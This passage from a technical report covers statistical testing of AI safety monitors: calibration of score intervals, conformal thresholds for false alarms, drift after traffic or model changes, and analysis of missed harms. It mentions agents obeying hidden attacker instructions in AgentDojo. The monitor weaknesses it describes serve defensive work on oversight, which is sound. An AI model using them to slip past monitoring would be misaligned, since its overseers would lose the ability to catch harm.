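LR is zero when the observed exception rate equals the stated rate, and it grows as the observed rate moves further above or below the stated one. If the true rate equals the stated rate and exceptions are independent, LR approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so it exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

Suppose the company labels 300 transcripts with 90% intervals and finds 45 exceptions, where it expected 30. Then

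LR = 2 [45 ln(0.15/0.10) + 255 ln(0.85/0.90)] = 2 (18.25 − 14.58) ≈ 7.3

so the company can reject the promised rate. A count this far from 30 would occur less than 1% of the time if the intervals were correct. Errors in the reviewers' grades would also push references outside the intervals, so the company should rule those out before blaming the monitor.

A sample of 300 is enough to find moderate faults in 90% intervals. If a normal forecast has 80% of the correct width, the reference score falls outside the interval 19% of the time, and the test would reject the forecast in 99% of samples. At 90% of the correct width, the score falls outside 14% of the time, and the test would reject the forecast in about 58% of samples.

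Campbell (2005), in *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures*, points out that Kupiec's formula contains the logarithm of zero when there are no exceptions. A simpler statistic avoids the problem:

z = √n (p̂ − p)/√(p(1 − p))

Here z is 2.9, which leads to the same conclusion. For very small counts, exact binomial probabilities are safer than either approximation.

### Testing each end separately

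Misses above and below the interval have very different consequences for safety. If the reference score falls below the interval, the monitor overrated the transcript and a reviewer may waste some time, but if it falls above, the monitor underrated the transcript and a serious incident may go unread.

Suppose the 300 transcripts had exactly 30 exceptions, 25 above the interval and 5 below. The total matches the stated rate of 10%, so Kupiec's statistic is zero. But if the stated rate was 5% at each end, the company should have found about 15 above. Applying the formula to each end separately, with p = 0.05, gives 5.9 for the upper end, which has too many exceptions, and 9.4 for the lower end, which has too few. Both exceed 5.02, the critical value the company should use for each test because it is running two. These intervals are about the right width but are too low.

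Some methods guarantee only the total rate of exceptions, not how they divide between the two ends. An uneven split is consistent with that guarantee, but the company still needs to know about it. The limits of the scale also affect the split, because no reference score can fall above an interval that ends at 10. A monitor that often states "8 to 10" will have few exceptions at the top for that reason alone.

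Counting exceptions also ignores their size. If an interval ends at 4, reference scores of 5 and 10 each count as one exception. Lopez (1998), in *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates*, suggested scoring each exception as 1 plus the square of its distance from the limit, which would give 2 for the reference of 5 and 37 for the reference of 10. However, calculating the total to expect from a correct model requires assuming a distribution for the outcomes.

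### How power falls in the tail

A 90% interval provides little information about catastrophes, so a safety team may want limits that severities exceed only 1% or 0.1% of the time. Tests of such limits are much less likely to detect errors. Campbell reports Kupiec's calculation for a bank whose losses exceed its stated limit on 3% of days instead of 1%. A test would detect the problem only 65% of the time with one year of daily data, and about 90% of the time with two.

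Banking regulators faced the same trade-off when they set their rule in the 1990s. They accepted a model with up to four exceptions in 250 days, raised the bank's capital requirement in steps from five exceptions, and judged the model inaccurate at ten or more. A model whose 1% limit is correct has five or more exceptions about 11% of the time, while a model whose true rate is 3% has four or fewer about 13% of the time.

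At an exception rate of 0.1%, the company would expect 0.3 exceptions in 300 transcripts. Two exceptions would be enough for Kupiec's test to reject the limit. But even if the true rate were five times as high, the company would find two or more only 44% of the time.

Showing that a limit is safe takes far more data than that. By the 3/n limit from the previous section, ruling out an exception rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 independent transcripts with no exceptions. The exact minimum is 2,995, the smallest n for which 0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05. A single exception raises the requirement to about 4,740 transcripts. Even good monitors will often fail this test. If a monitor's true exception rate is 0.05%, half the permitted rate, the chance of finding no exceptions in 2,995 transcripts is only 22%.

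### Exceptions that come in clusters

A monitor can have the right number of exceptions overall and still be faulty if those exceptions cluster in time. Suppose an update gives the company's agents a new tool, and the monitor scores everything they do with it too low until someone corrects its instructions. The exception rate over three months might be exactly the expected 10%, but it would be far higher in the weeks after the update.

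Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating Interval Forecasts*, argued that testing the average rate is not enough when uncertainty changes over time. His test puts the cases in time order and checks whether an exception is more likely straight after another exception. Suppose the company's 300 transcripts contain 30 exceptions, and 10 of them immediately follow another one. There are 299 pairs of neighbours:

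| Earlier transcript | Next is an exception | Next is not an exception |
|---|---|---|
| Exception | 10 | 20 |
| No exception | 20 | 249 |

An exception follows another exception 33% of the time, but follows an ordinary transcript only 7% of the time. Let nᵢⱼ be the count in row i and column j, πᵢⱼ that count's share of its row, and πⱼ the share of all pairs that fall in column j. The statistic is

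LR = 2 Σ nᵢⱼ ln(πᵢⱼ/πⱼ) ≈ 14.2

and the critical value is again 3.84. To test the rate and the clustering together, the company adds this to Kupiec's statistic and uses a critical value of 5.99. Kupiec's statistic is zero here, so the joint test rejects the intervals entirely because of the clustering.

The test makes sense only if the transcripts have a meaningful order. Deployment transcripts can be ordered by start time, and the steps within one long transcript are also in order. Benchmark sessions usually have no meaningful order, so the result would depend on how the file happened to be arranged. The company can instead compare a benchmark's exception rates between task types or failure types. Wallis, in *Chi-squared tests of interval and density forecasts*, recasts both Kupiec's and Christoffersen's tests as chi-squared tests on tables of counts and derives exact distributions for small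 samples.

Sampling can also cause the test to miss short faults. If the company labels 300 transcripts spread over a week, neighbouring transcripts are about 34 minutes apart, so a ten-minute fault will rarely affect two in a row. Christoffersen's original test is inappropriate when uncertainty follows a periodic pattern, as it may at a company whose agents run large unattended jobs every night. Clements and Taylor (2003) showed this limitation in *Evaluating interval forecasts of high-frequency financial data* and considered a regression-based test instead.

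Testing for clusters can add only modest power. Lopez simulated returns whose variance changed from day to day and tested several models' 1% limits. One model assumed a constant standard deviation about 82% of the true long-run value. Kupiec's test rejected it in 52% of simulations and the joint test in 56%. Another model had the correct long-run variance but ignored the daily changes, and the rejection rates were 21% and 25%. Pajhede (2017) notes that Christoffersen's test may lack power because it compares each case only with the one immediately before it. In the far tail, adjacent exceptions are rare. With 300 transcripts and a 1% exception rate, the expected number is 0.03.

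### Setting the width from held-out errors

Instead of trusting a monitor's own intervals, the company can build them from its past errors. The standard method is split conformal prediction. Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe its simplest form, which has three steps:

1. Take n labelled transcripts that the company did not use to build the monitor, and record the absolute difference between each score and its reference.
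2. Sort these errors and find the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the permitted exception rate.
3. Give every new transcript an interval that extends this distance above and below its score.

With 499 labelled transcripts and α = 0.1, the company uses the 450th smallest error. If that error is 2.4 points, a transcript scored 4.1 gets an interval from 1.7 to 6.5.

The guarantee rests on the same argument as the flat rank histogram. If the new transcript is exchangeable with the 499 labelled ones, its error is equally likely to have any of the 500 ranks, so there is at least a 450/500, or 90%, chance that it is no larger than the 450th smallest labelled error. If no errors are tied, coverage is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). These bounds hold whatever the quality of the monitor, but a poor monitor gets wide intervals.

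This procedure still needs data in the tail. For an exception rate of 0.1%, the position in step 2 is within the list only if n is at least 999, and at n = 999 it is the largest error. With fewer transcripts, only an interval covering the whole scale can guarantee that rate.

The 90% coverage is an average over all the sets of labelled transcripts the company might have drawn. With 100 labelled transcripts, the true coverage varies from one set to another with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. If the traffic changes, the guarantee no longer applies, so the company should keep running coverage tests on recent transcripts.

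### Results for language models as graders

Three studies have applied conformal prediction to models that grade the quality of text or answers from 1 to 5. None involves safety monitors, but they get scores from similar models in the same way. All three aimed for 90% coverage, and the widest possible interval, from 1 to 5, has a width of 4.

In September 2025, Sheng and colleagues compared nine conformal methods with three judges: GPT-4o mini, Qwen2.5-72B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The data included 1,600 summaries, each graded by three people on four qualities, and four sets of about 200 reasoning problems. They set the intervals on half of each dataset and tested them on the other half, repeating this with 30 random splits. Most of the methods learn how human grades depend on the log-probabilities of the five score tokens. One of the best, R2CCP, trains a small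 neural network to predict a full distribution over grades.

On the summaries, R2CCP's intervals covered between 89.4% and 90.9% of human grades, depending on the judge and the quality being graded. On the reasoning problems, they covered only 84% to 88%. CHR, which builds a histogram of likely grades, covered between 69% and 82% on the reasoning problems. Conformalized quantile regression (CQR) covered at least 94% there, but its intervals were around 3 to 3.8 points wide.

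Sheng and colleagues suggest that the reasoning sets were too small for good calibration, but size alone can't explain the result, because the guarantee holds on average for any sample size and splitting a dataset at random makes the halves exchangeable. A more likely cause is that the more elaborate methods have to be trained. If a method is trained on the same items that later set its interval width, its errors will be smaller on those items than on new ones, and the intervals will be too narrow. The effect would be largest in small datasets, which fits the finding that coverage rose towards 90% as the calibration set grew.

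Two other methods treated the judge's token probabilities directly as the chances of each grade. GPT-4o mini's fluency scores were off by almost 2 points on average, and for these scores, one of the two methods produced intervals that contained less than 14% of the human grades. Calling a method conformal therefore doesn't remove the need to count how often grades fall outside its intervals on fresh data.

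*VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, April 2026) tested judges that assess answers to questions about images. It used 5,717 answers from 14 kinds of task, each graded by one person, with ten random splits. R2CCP's coverage was close to the target for all three judges, at 89% to 90%, but its intervals were 2.85 to 3.13 points wide.

The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash show how conformal prediction can correct a narrow distribution. Gemini put more than 99% of its probability on a single grade for 83% of the answers, but its grade matched the human one only 32% of the time. Even if all the matches were among those confident answers, Gemini was right on at most 39% of them. It still had the narrowest conformal intervals of the three judges, because the small differences among its remaining probabilities helped predict the human grade.

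Interval width also varied with the material. For one judge, LLaVA-Critic-7B, intervals averaged 2.08 points on questions about aesthetics and 3.50 on infographics. On a separate set of 8,726 image captions, each graded by several people, they averaged only 0.68 points, with 90% coverage. Kumar and colleagues attribute the narrower intervals to a clearer task and cleaner labels, but both changed at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

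In *Robust Conformal Consensus*, Liu (September 2026) combined the intervals of Sheng and colleagues' three judges by taking a weighted average of their endpoints, then adjusted the width on another tenth of the data. The paper reports more stable intervals but provides little independent evidence. Its single-judge results match Sheng and colleagues' to two decimal places, although Liu used 40% of the data for calibration instead of 50%, and its combined results are close to the average of the three judges. With CHR on one reasoning set, for example, the judges' coverage was 73.1%, 76.5% and 72.7%, and the combined coverage was 74.0%. By the paper's theorem, the final adjustment should have raised combined coverage to at least 90%.

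Kumar and colleagues also gave R2CCP the token probabilities from all three judges together. The intervals were 3.14 points wide, compared with 2.85 for Gemini alone.

### Rounding, and intervals that cover everything

Conformal methods usually produce intervals with fractional ends, but most grades are whole numbers. An interval from 2.2 to 3.9 contains only one possible grade, 3. Rounding its ends inwards doesn't change coverage, because the interval still contains only 3. Rounding them outwards gives 2 to 4, which contains three grades, so coverage can rise sharply.

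The table shows coverage and average width before and after rounding for some of the combinations in the two main studies. The summaries and reasoning problems come from Sheng and colleagues, and the image answers from Kumar and colleagues.

| Material | Judge and method | Coverage before | Width before | Coverage after | Width after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, consistency | GPT-4o mini, R2CCP | 90.9% | 0.69 | 92.2% | 0.68 |
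| Summaries, coherence | GPT-4o mini, R2CCP | 89.6% | 2.62 | 92.8% | 2.62 |
| Reasoning (DROP) | GPT-4o mini, CHR | 68.9% | 1.86 | 78.9% | 1.87 |
| Image answers | Gemini 2.5 Flash, R2CCP | 89.8% | 2.85 | 98.0% | 3.41 |
| Image answers | LLaVA-Critic-7B, R2CCP | 90.0% | 3.05 | 98.1% | 3.60 |
| Image answers | LLaVA-Critic-7B, CQR | 99.6% | 3.95 | 100% | 4.00 |

In the first three rows, the average width barely changed, so some interval endpoints must have moved inwards while others moved outwards. In the image study, the R2CCP intervals grew by more than half a point. Only outward rounding could have widened them, but the formula Kumar and colleagues give rounds inwards.

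Most of these intervals are useless, even though 98% coverage looks better than 90%. After rounding, 69% of LLaVA-Critic's intervals spanned more than three-quarters of the scale. Since their ends are whole numbers, these intervals ran from 1 to 5. CQR gave this interval to every answer. It covers the whole scale, so it always contains the reference score but gives no information about any particular answer.

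Kupiec's test does detect intervals like these, because it also rejects when there are too few exceptions. For 300 transcripts with no exceptions and an expected rate of 10%, the statistic is 63, but an analyst looking only for narrow distributions might still count that result as a pass. A monitor could also achieve exactly 90% coverage with useless intervals, by stating "1 to 10" for nine in ten transcripts, chosen at random, and an impossible severity for the rest. The company should therefore report interval widths alongside coverage, and the share of intervals that lie entirely on one side of its flagging threshold, since only those intervals determine whether to flag a transcript.

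When scores are whole numbers, a coverage test can also miss a distribution that is too narrow. For example, the monitor that put 20% on a severity of 3, 50% on 4, 10% on 5, 15% on 8 and 5% on 9 gave the range 3 to 5 only 80% of the probability. The shortest interval with at least 90% is therefore 3 to 8, which holds 95%. If 300 transcripts had this distribution, it would imply 15 exceptions. Finding 30 would match the nominal 10% rate exactly, but it is twice the implied number, and Kupiec's statistic with p = 0.05 is 12.4. When a monitor gives full distributions, the company should add up the probability outside each interval and use the total as the expected count.

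### Coverage for severe transcripts alone

All the guarantees so far hold on average across all transcripts. If one transcript in 1,000 is harmful, the intervals could contain the reference score for 99.9% of transcripts and miss it for every harmful one.

Kumar and colleagues found that coverage fell to 88.9% for the answers that people had given the lowest grade. All three judges overrated these answers, by 0.9 to 2.0 points on average. For a monitor, the equivalent error would be to underrate how bad the worst transcripts are.

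However, low coverage of severe transcripts doesn't prove that a monitor's distributions are too narrow. As with rank histograms, selecting transcripts by their reference score makes even a calibrated monitor look overconfident. A test for narrowness should instead group transcripts by something the company knew beforehand, such as the task type or the stated interval. Coverage by reference severity is still worth measuring because it shows how often the intervals will miss the reference score when harm occurs.

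Conformal prediction can provide a separate guarantee for each group. In the Mondrian version, the company sorts its labelled transcripts into groups and sets each group's interval width using only that group's errors. Kumar and colleagues did this for easy, medium and hard tasks with rounded intervals. The average interval for easy tasks narrowed from 3.55 to 2.96 points. Intervals for hard tasks widened slightly, and their coverage rose from 96.7% to 98.2%.

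Severity is harder to use as a group because the company doesn't know a new transcript's true severity. It can instead decide separately whether each severe grade belongs in the interval. Suppose it has 99 labelled transcripts with reference scores of 8 or more, and records how far the monitor's score fell below each reference. If the 90th smallest shortfall is 4 points, the interval includes every severe grade that is at most 4 points above the monitor's score. At least 90% of future severe transcripts will then have their true severity inside the interval, provided they are exchangeable with the 99.

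The drawback is that every transcript scored 4 or higher, including many harmless ones, gets an interval that reaches 8 or beyond. The company would also need to find those 99 transcripts. If one transcript in 1,000 is that severe, reviewers would have to read about 99,000 randomly chosen ones. Planting failures takes much less work, but planted failures may be easier to notice than real ones, and then the guarantee wouldn't apply to real failures.

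## False-alarm thresholds: does the benign tail hold on new data?

Severe transcripts are rare and benign ones are plentiful, so the company can test its flagging threshold much more precisely on benign transcripts. Every threshold depends on an estimate of the upper tail of benign scores. If the estimated tail is too narrow, reviewers get more false alarms than planned.

When a threshold is set so that exactly the permitted share of benign transcripts in a labelled sample score above it, the false-alarm rate on new data often exceeds the limit. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) showed this in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*. They simulated 1,000 datasets, each with about 500 benign items, and used each one to set a threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate. Only about half of the thresholds had a true rate below 5%, and cross-validation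 did no better.

The method is even less reliable for very low false-alarm rates. In a sample of 2,000 benign transcripts, a limit of 0.1% allows two false alarms. A threshold that flags exactly two transcripts has a true false-alarm rate above 0.1% in about 68% of samples.

### A guarantee from ranked scores

A safer method uses only the ranks of the benign scores. Let T be the r-th largest of m benign scores, and let q be the probability that a new benign score exceeds T. If the scores are independent draws from one continuous distribution, the share of the distribution lying above each score is uniform between 0 and 1. Since q is the r-th smallest of these m shares, it follows a Beta(r, m − r + 1) distribution, with mean r/(m + 1).

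The rate q exceeds a limit α only if fewer than r of the m scores came from the top α of the distribution. The probability of that is

P(q > α) = Σ C(m, j) αʲ (1 − α)ᵐ⁻ʲ, summed over j from 0 to r − 1

The company picks the largest r for which this probability is at most δ. With δ = 0.05, it can be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate is no higher than α, whatever the shape of the score distribution.

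The strictest threshold available is the highest score in the sample, where r = 1 and the probability is (1 − α)ᵐ. Setting this to at most δ gives the smallest usable sample:

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

The table shows this minimum at 95% confidence, and how many benign transcripts the threshold may flag in larger samples.

| Limit on false alarms | Smallest sample | Flags allowed in 2,000 | Flags allowed in 10,000 |
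|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 83 (4.2%) | 463 (4.6%) |
| 1% | 299 | 12 (0.6%) | 83 (0.8%) |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | No valid threshold | 4 (0.04%) |

The company's 2,000 benign transcripts are too few to support a false-alarm limit of 0.1%. Even if the company flags only transcripts that score above all 2,000, the true false-alarm rate will exceed the limit in 14% of samples of this size. A threshold higher than any observed score might be strict enough, but choosing one requires a model of the tail.

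Using the smallest possible sample also means missing harmful transcripts that the company could have flagged with a larger one. With 59 benign transcripts, the threshold for a 5% limit has an average false-alarm rate of 1 in 60, or 1.7%, so it is much stricter than the company needs.

Reviewers need to read only the highest-scoring transcripts in the sample. For a 1% limit and 2,000 randomly chosen transcripts, they can start at the highest score and read down until they have found 13 benign ones. The score of the thirteenth is the threshold. Any harmful transcripts further down barely matter, because they only make m slightly smaller than assumed. Reviewers can't skip the top of the list, because if one transcript in 1,000 is harmful, harmful transcripts could make up half of those above a 0.1% threshold. Counting them as benign would push the threshold too high.

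### Tied scores

With whole-number scores, the monitor should flag only transcripts that score strictly above T. Suppose 9 of the 2,000 benign transcripts score 8 or more and another 51 score 7, so the thirteenth-largest score is 7. Flagging only scores above 7 gives 9 false alarms in the sample, or 0.45%. Flagging scores of 7 as well gives 60, or 3%, which is three times the limit.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) proves that the Beta bound still holds for tied scores under this rule. Ties can only reduce the share of scores strictly above T, so they make the threshold more cautious. An earlier version of Gao's code also raised an alarm when a score equalled T, but no test score equalled T, so correcting the rule changed no results.

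In this example, the company wanted a limit of 1%. It could have flagged up to 0.6% of the sample, but had to use a threshold that flags 0.45%. Probability-weighted averages have fewer ties than whole-number scores, so using them would bring the flagged share closer to 0.6%.

### False alarms per step and per transcript

Many monitors score every step an agent takes and raise an alarm if any score is too high. A threshold that gives 5% false alarms per step can then give far more per transcript. If the steps are independent and each has false-alarm rate p, the chance of at least one false alarm in n steps is

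1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a false-alarm rate of p = 5% per step, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23% over five independent steps, 40% over ten and 64% over twenty. To keep that chance at 5% over ten steps, the company would need a per-step rate of about 0.5%.

Steps in the same transcript are rarely independent, so a 5% false-alarm rate per step doesn't determine how much work reviewers will have. Over ten steps, the share of benign transcripts with at least one false alarm could be anywhere from 5%, if the same transcripts set off an alarm at every step, to 50%, if no transcript sets off more than one.

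The solution is to rank benign transcripts by their highest score. The sample size m is then the number of transcripts, so ten steps from each of six transcripts give m = 6, not 60. If reviewers handle all of an agent's attempts at a task together, the unit should be the task, and the company should use the highest score across all the attempts.

### Guarantees that hold on average

In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to monitors that can stop a model while it is still writing. After each step, a second model estimates how likely the output is to be safe, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time this estimate falls below a threshold. They count false alarms per output, so a safe output counts only once even if its estimate falls below the threshold several times.

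They set the threshold in two ways. The first, conformal risk control, guarantees the false-alarm rate on average over all the calibration samples the company might have drawn. If k of n safe outputs would set off an alarm, the method accepts the threshold when

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε

where ε is the limit. The second guarantees the rate with a chosen confidence, such as 95%, as the Beta calculation does, but it uses a more general statistical bound.

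The difference matters for small samples. With 99 safe outputs and a limit of 5%, conformal risk control allows four false alarms in the sample, while the Beta calculation allows one. If scores are continuous, the conformal threshold's false-alarm rate averages exactly 5% across calibration samples, but it exceeds 5% for 44% of them. Conformal risk control also catches more unsafe outputs and needs only 19 safe outputs for a 5% limit, while the Beta calculation needs 59. A company that sets one threshold and keeps it for a year would probably prefer the Beta calculation's stronger guarantee, since its false-alarm rate for the whole year depends on a single calibration sample.

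Schirmer and colleagues tested both methods on mathematical solutions, where "unsafe" meant incorrect, and on two sets of harmful text. False-alarm rates stayed within their limits throughout. Detection depended mostly on the quality of the safety scores. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary of the work, reports that conformal risk control with a 20% false-alarm limit caught about 99.5% of harmful outputs when the scoring model had been trained for that kind of text. It caught only 32% of harmful conversations in an Anthropic red-teaming dataset, where Llama Guard supplied the scores.

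A more complex method called e-valuator, which uses the whole history of scores, caught 54% of those conversations. But it raised its alarms later, on average after 55% of the conversation instead of 26%.

These guarantees assume that the calibration outputs are exchangeable with the ones the monitor will see in deployment. The calibration and test data came from the same datasets, so the experiments confirm that the methods work when the assumption holds, but don't test whether it holds in practice. Longer tasks alone could break the assumption, because each extra step gives the monitor another chance to raise a false alarm. Gao notes that the 95% guarantee also requires the units to be independent.

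### Four monitors at a fixed threshold

Gao's study from October 2026 applied the Beta calculation to activation probes in four settings:

- **High-stakes requests:** whether a user's request involves high stakes.
- **Refusals:** whether a small Llama model will refuse a request, judged before it writes anything.
- **AgentDojo:** whether an agent that has just read an attacker's hidden instruction will carry it out.
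- **ST-WebAgentBench:** whether an agent using customer-management software will fail its task.

Gao fixed every threshold at 95% confidence before testing. Negative units in the table are those where the event did not occur. The first two rows show results for a monitor that combines activations with visible text, and the other rows show results for activations alone.

| Setting | Negative units for calibration | AUROC | 5% limit: false alarms, caught | 10% limit: false alarms, caught |
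|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 69 | 0.957 | 0.7%, 64% | 2.3%, 74% |
| Refusals | 372 | 0.935 | 2.4%, 72% | 9.1%, 78% |
| AgentDojo, last token | 100 | 0.803 | 0%, 5% | 18.7%, 53% |
| AgentDojo, average of all tokens | 100 | 0.922 | 0%, 0% | 0%, 11% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold |

Every AUROC in the table is above 0.8, but no monitor met Gao's requirement of catching 80% of events at both limits. There are three reasons, and each needs a different remedy.

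**Small samples can make a threshold stricter than necessary or impossible to set.** ST-WebAgentBench had 23 negative units, but even a 10% limit requires 29. Gao therefore set no threshold, and the monitor never raised an alarm. Reporting a false-alarm rate of zero would have been misleading, because a monitor that is switched off has the same rate. The high-stakes monitor had 69 negative units, and its threshold for a 5% limit was their highest score, which gives an average false-alarm rate of only 1.4%. A larger sample would have allowed a lower threshold and probably more detections.

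More data wouldn't have helped much with refusals at the 5% limit. When Gao set the threshold at a nominal 5%, without the margin for sampling error, the probe that uses activations alone caught 75% of refusals, compared with 72% at the certified threshold. The remaining refusals scored no higher than many requests that the model went on to answer.

The AgentDojo monitor that averages activations is a more extreme case. It had an AUROC of 0.92, but at the 5% threshold it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the attacker. This can happen if, for example, 8% of safe attempts score higher than every unsafe attempt and the other 92% score lower than every unsafe attempt. The AUROC is then 0.92, but any threshold that catches an unsafe attempt also flags at least 8% of safe ones.

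The two figures also use different units, since the AUROC compares individual attempts while each of the 38 cases groups up to ten attempts at the same task. Gao had planned for at least 40 unsafe cases and classed the test as too small. Even so, a monitor that caught more than about 8% of such cases would be unlikely to miss all 38.

Training a monitor for low false-alarm rates may improve separation, but Gao's results were mixed. For refusals, one version lowered the AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918 but raised detection at the 10% limit from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. A similar attempt at the 5% limit cut detection from 72% to 57%.

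The AgentDojo monitor that reads the last token had enough data for a 10% false-alarm limit. Its threshold was the fifth-highest score among 100 safe calibration cases, so about 4 of the 75 safe test cases should have set off an alarm, but 14 (18.7%) did. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would have been 0.0017. Two other monitors, one using visible text and one combining text with activations, each had 15 false alarms. This suggests that the test cases differed from the calibration cases, rather than that one probe was faulty.

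The probability of 0.0017 assumes that the cases are independent, but they came from only four groups of tasks. Similar cases may have set off alarms together, which would weaken the evidence for a shift. The company would have too many false alarms either way.

The result also depends on treating ten attempts as one unit. A safe case counted as a false alarm if any of its safe attempts scored above the threshold. When Gao used only the first attempt at each task and set new thresholds, the combined monitor's false-alarm rate at the 10% limit was 12% instead of 20%. That analysis included only 34 safe cases, so 12% is consistent with the 10% limit.

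### A test for shift

The company can use Gao's calculation on its own monitor. Suppose it sets a threshold at the r-th largest of m benign scores and then checks n new benign transcripts. If the old and new scores are independent draws from the same distribution, the number of false alarms K follows a beta-binomial distribution:

P(K = k) = C(n, k) B(k + r, n − k + m − r + 1) / B(r, m − r + 1)

where B is the beta function. This is the usual binomial formula averaged over the uncertainty in the true false-alarm rate.

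Of the company's 2,000 benign transcripts, 2 (0.1%) reached its threshold of 9. Suppose it checks 500 new benign transcripts and finds 5 that score 9 or more. The third-highest original score was the first below 9, so r is 3, and the probability of 5 or more is about 0.005. That is good evidence that the benign tail has moved or that the new transcripts are not independent.

A simpler calculation that treats the 0.1% as exact would give a probability of 0.0002, more than 25 times smaller. The results differ because two transcripts are very little evidence about a rate, so some of the apparent shift could be an error in the original estimate.

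### How much thresholds drift

Several studies from 2026 set a threshold on one kind of benign data and measured false alarms on another. The false-alarm rate was often off by a factor of two or more, and sometimes by much more.

Curated test prompts are a poor substitute for real traffic. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, used 200 prompts from Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions, to set a threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate for a jailbreak detector called MTK. On real users' prompts from the ToxicChat dataset, the detector's false-alarm rate was 12% to 27%, depending on which of four language models it monitored. Sampling error can't explain this, because a 5% threshold set on 200 prompts should rarely have a true rate above about 8%. Recalibrating on real traffic improved the false-alarm rate but exposed large gaps in detection for some kinds of attack.

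Thresholds can also fail to transfer between two sets of real conversations. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set each monitor to flag 1% of 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The same thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of prompts from LMSYS-Chat, another such collection. Keeping the rate at 1% on LMSYS-Chat required thresholds that flagged only 0.2% to 0.5% of WildChat prompts. With 10,000 prompts, the sampling error on a 1% rate is only about 0.1 percentage points, so almost all of the gap comes from the difference between the collections.

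A sample with no false alarms can be especially misleading if its items resemble one another. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a detector based on text similarity flagged none of 192 harmless calibration replies from either of two models. If those replies had been independent, the true false-alarm rate would probably have been below 1.6%. But replies to the same template have much in common, so the 192 replies may contain far fewer independent units. On new request templates and source formats, the detector flagged 7.8% of one model's harmless replies and 35.9% of the other's. The templates and formats changed together, so the results don't show which was responsible.

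The largest errors came from detectors that learn what safe text looks like and flag anything unusual. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur et al., 2026) tested one such detector on six language models. At a threshold that flagged 5% of familiar safe data, it flagged between 12% and 92% of harmless text from two new sources. This is partly by design, because the detector flags unusual text whether or not it is harmful.

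Chen and colleagues also found that a single threshold can produce very different false-alarm rates on different kinds of familiar text. They divided safe data for one model into clusters of similar items. A threshold with an overall false-alarm rate of 5% flagged nothing in 71 of the 98 clusters with enough data, and more than half of the items in 7. If a larger share of traffic falls into those 7 clusters, the overall rate rises even if the scores within each cluster stay the same.

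Adjusting the scores separately in each cluster reduced false alarms on the new sources to 4.1% or less for all six models. The adjustment used labels for 1% of the new harmless text and 1% of the unsafe text. The unsafe portion was more than 3,000 examples, which a company whose agents rarely cause harm may not have.

### When the model changes

An update to the model that an activation probe reads can change every score, so the benign tail can move even if the traffic stays the same. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes to flag 1% of benign prompts and then replaced the underlying model with a publicly released successor. Across 18 such comparisons, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 and fell by half or more in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

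The AUROC never changed by more than 0.006. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the AUROC unchanged, but more benign prompts cross a fixed threshold. If benign scores are normally distributed, an increase of 1.3 standard deviations raises the false-alarm rate from 1% to 15%. A company that checks only the AUROC after an update would miss the extra false alarms.

To fix this, the company keeps the benign prompts it used to set the threshold, runs them through the new model, and sets a new threshold on the new scores. In the first nine of Shire and Kim's comparisons, this brought the average false-alarm rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target without new labels. For agent transcripts, this works only if the new model can process the old transcripts. Old transcripts also can't show whether the new model's own behaviour produces different scores, so the company still needs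 fresh ones.

### Checking a threshold in use

The number of flags each week is a useful test of the company's false-alarm threshold. If about 100 of its 100,000 weekly transcripts are harmful and the false-alarm limit is 0.1%, the monitor should raise at most about 200 flags, even if it catches every harmful transcript. If it flags 1,000, either around 900 are false alarms or harmful transcripts have become much more common. Reviewers can find out which by reading a random sample of the flagged transcripts.

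A low flag count is harder to interpret. If benign scores have fallen, the company could lower its threshold and catch more harmful transcripts. But the scores of harmful transcripts may have fallen too, and the flag count doesn't show whether they have.

The company may also want separate thresholds for different types of task, so that one type doesn't produce most of the false alarms. Each threshold needs its own sample, with at least 299 benign transcripts for a 1% limit. With 20 types of task and 95% confidence for each, the chance that at least one type's false-alarm rate exceeds its limit could be as high as 64% if the samples are independent. To be 95% confident in all 20 together, the company can set δ to 0.0025 for each, which raises the minimum to 597 transcripts per type.

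## Held-out miss analysis: where missed harms score

A monitor can keep exactly to its false-alarm limit and still miss most harmful transcripts. To check for this, the company needs the scores of held-out harmful transcripts, because a count of misses alone doesn't show what would fix them. The procedure has three steps:

1. Collect harmful transcripts that nobody used to train the monitor, write its instructions or set its threshold.
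2. Run the monitor as it runs in deployment and record every score.
3. Sort the missed transcripts by score and read them, starting with the lowest.

Suppose the company flags transcripts that score 9 or more, and its monitor misses 60 of 200 held-out harmful transcripts, or 30%. If 48 of the 60 score 7 or 8 and the other 12 score 3 or less, lowering the threshold to 7 cuts the miss rate to 6%. If only 12 score 7 or 8 and 48 score 3 or less, the same change only cuts it to 24%.

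### Near misses and confident misses

A missed harm can score just below the threshold (a near miss) or near the bottom of the scale, where most benign transcripts are (a confident miss). For each miss, the company can calculate the share of benign transcripts that score at least as high. That share is the false-alarm rate it would have to accept to catch the miss by lowering the threshold. In the previous section's sample, 3% of benign transcripts scored 7 or more, so catching a harm that scored 7 would mean about 3,000 false alarms a week. Catching a harm that scored 1, the lowest possible score, would mean flagging every transcript.

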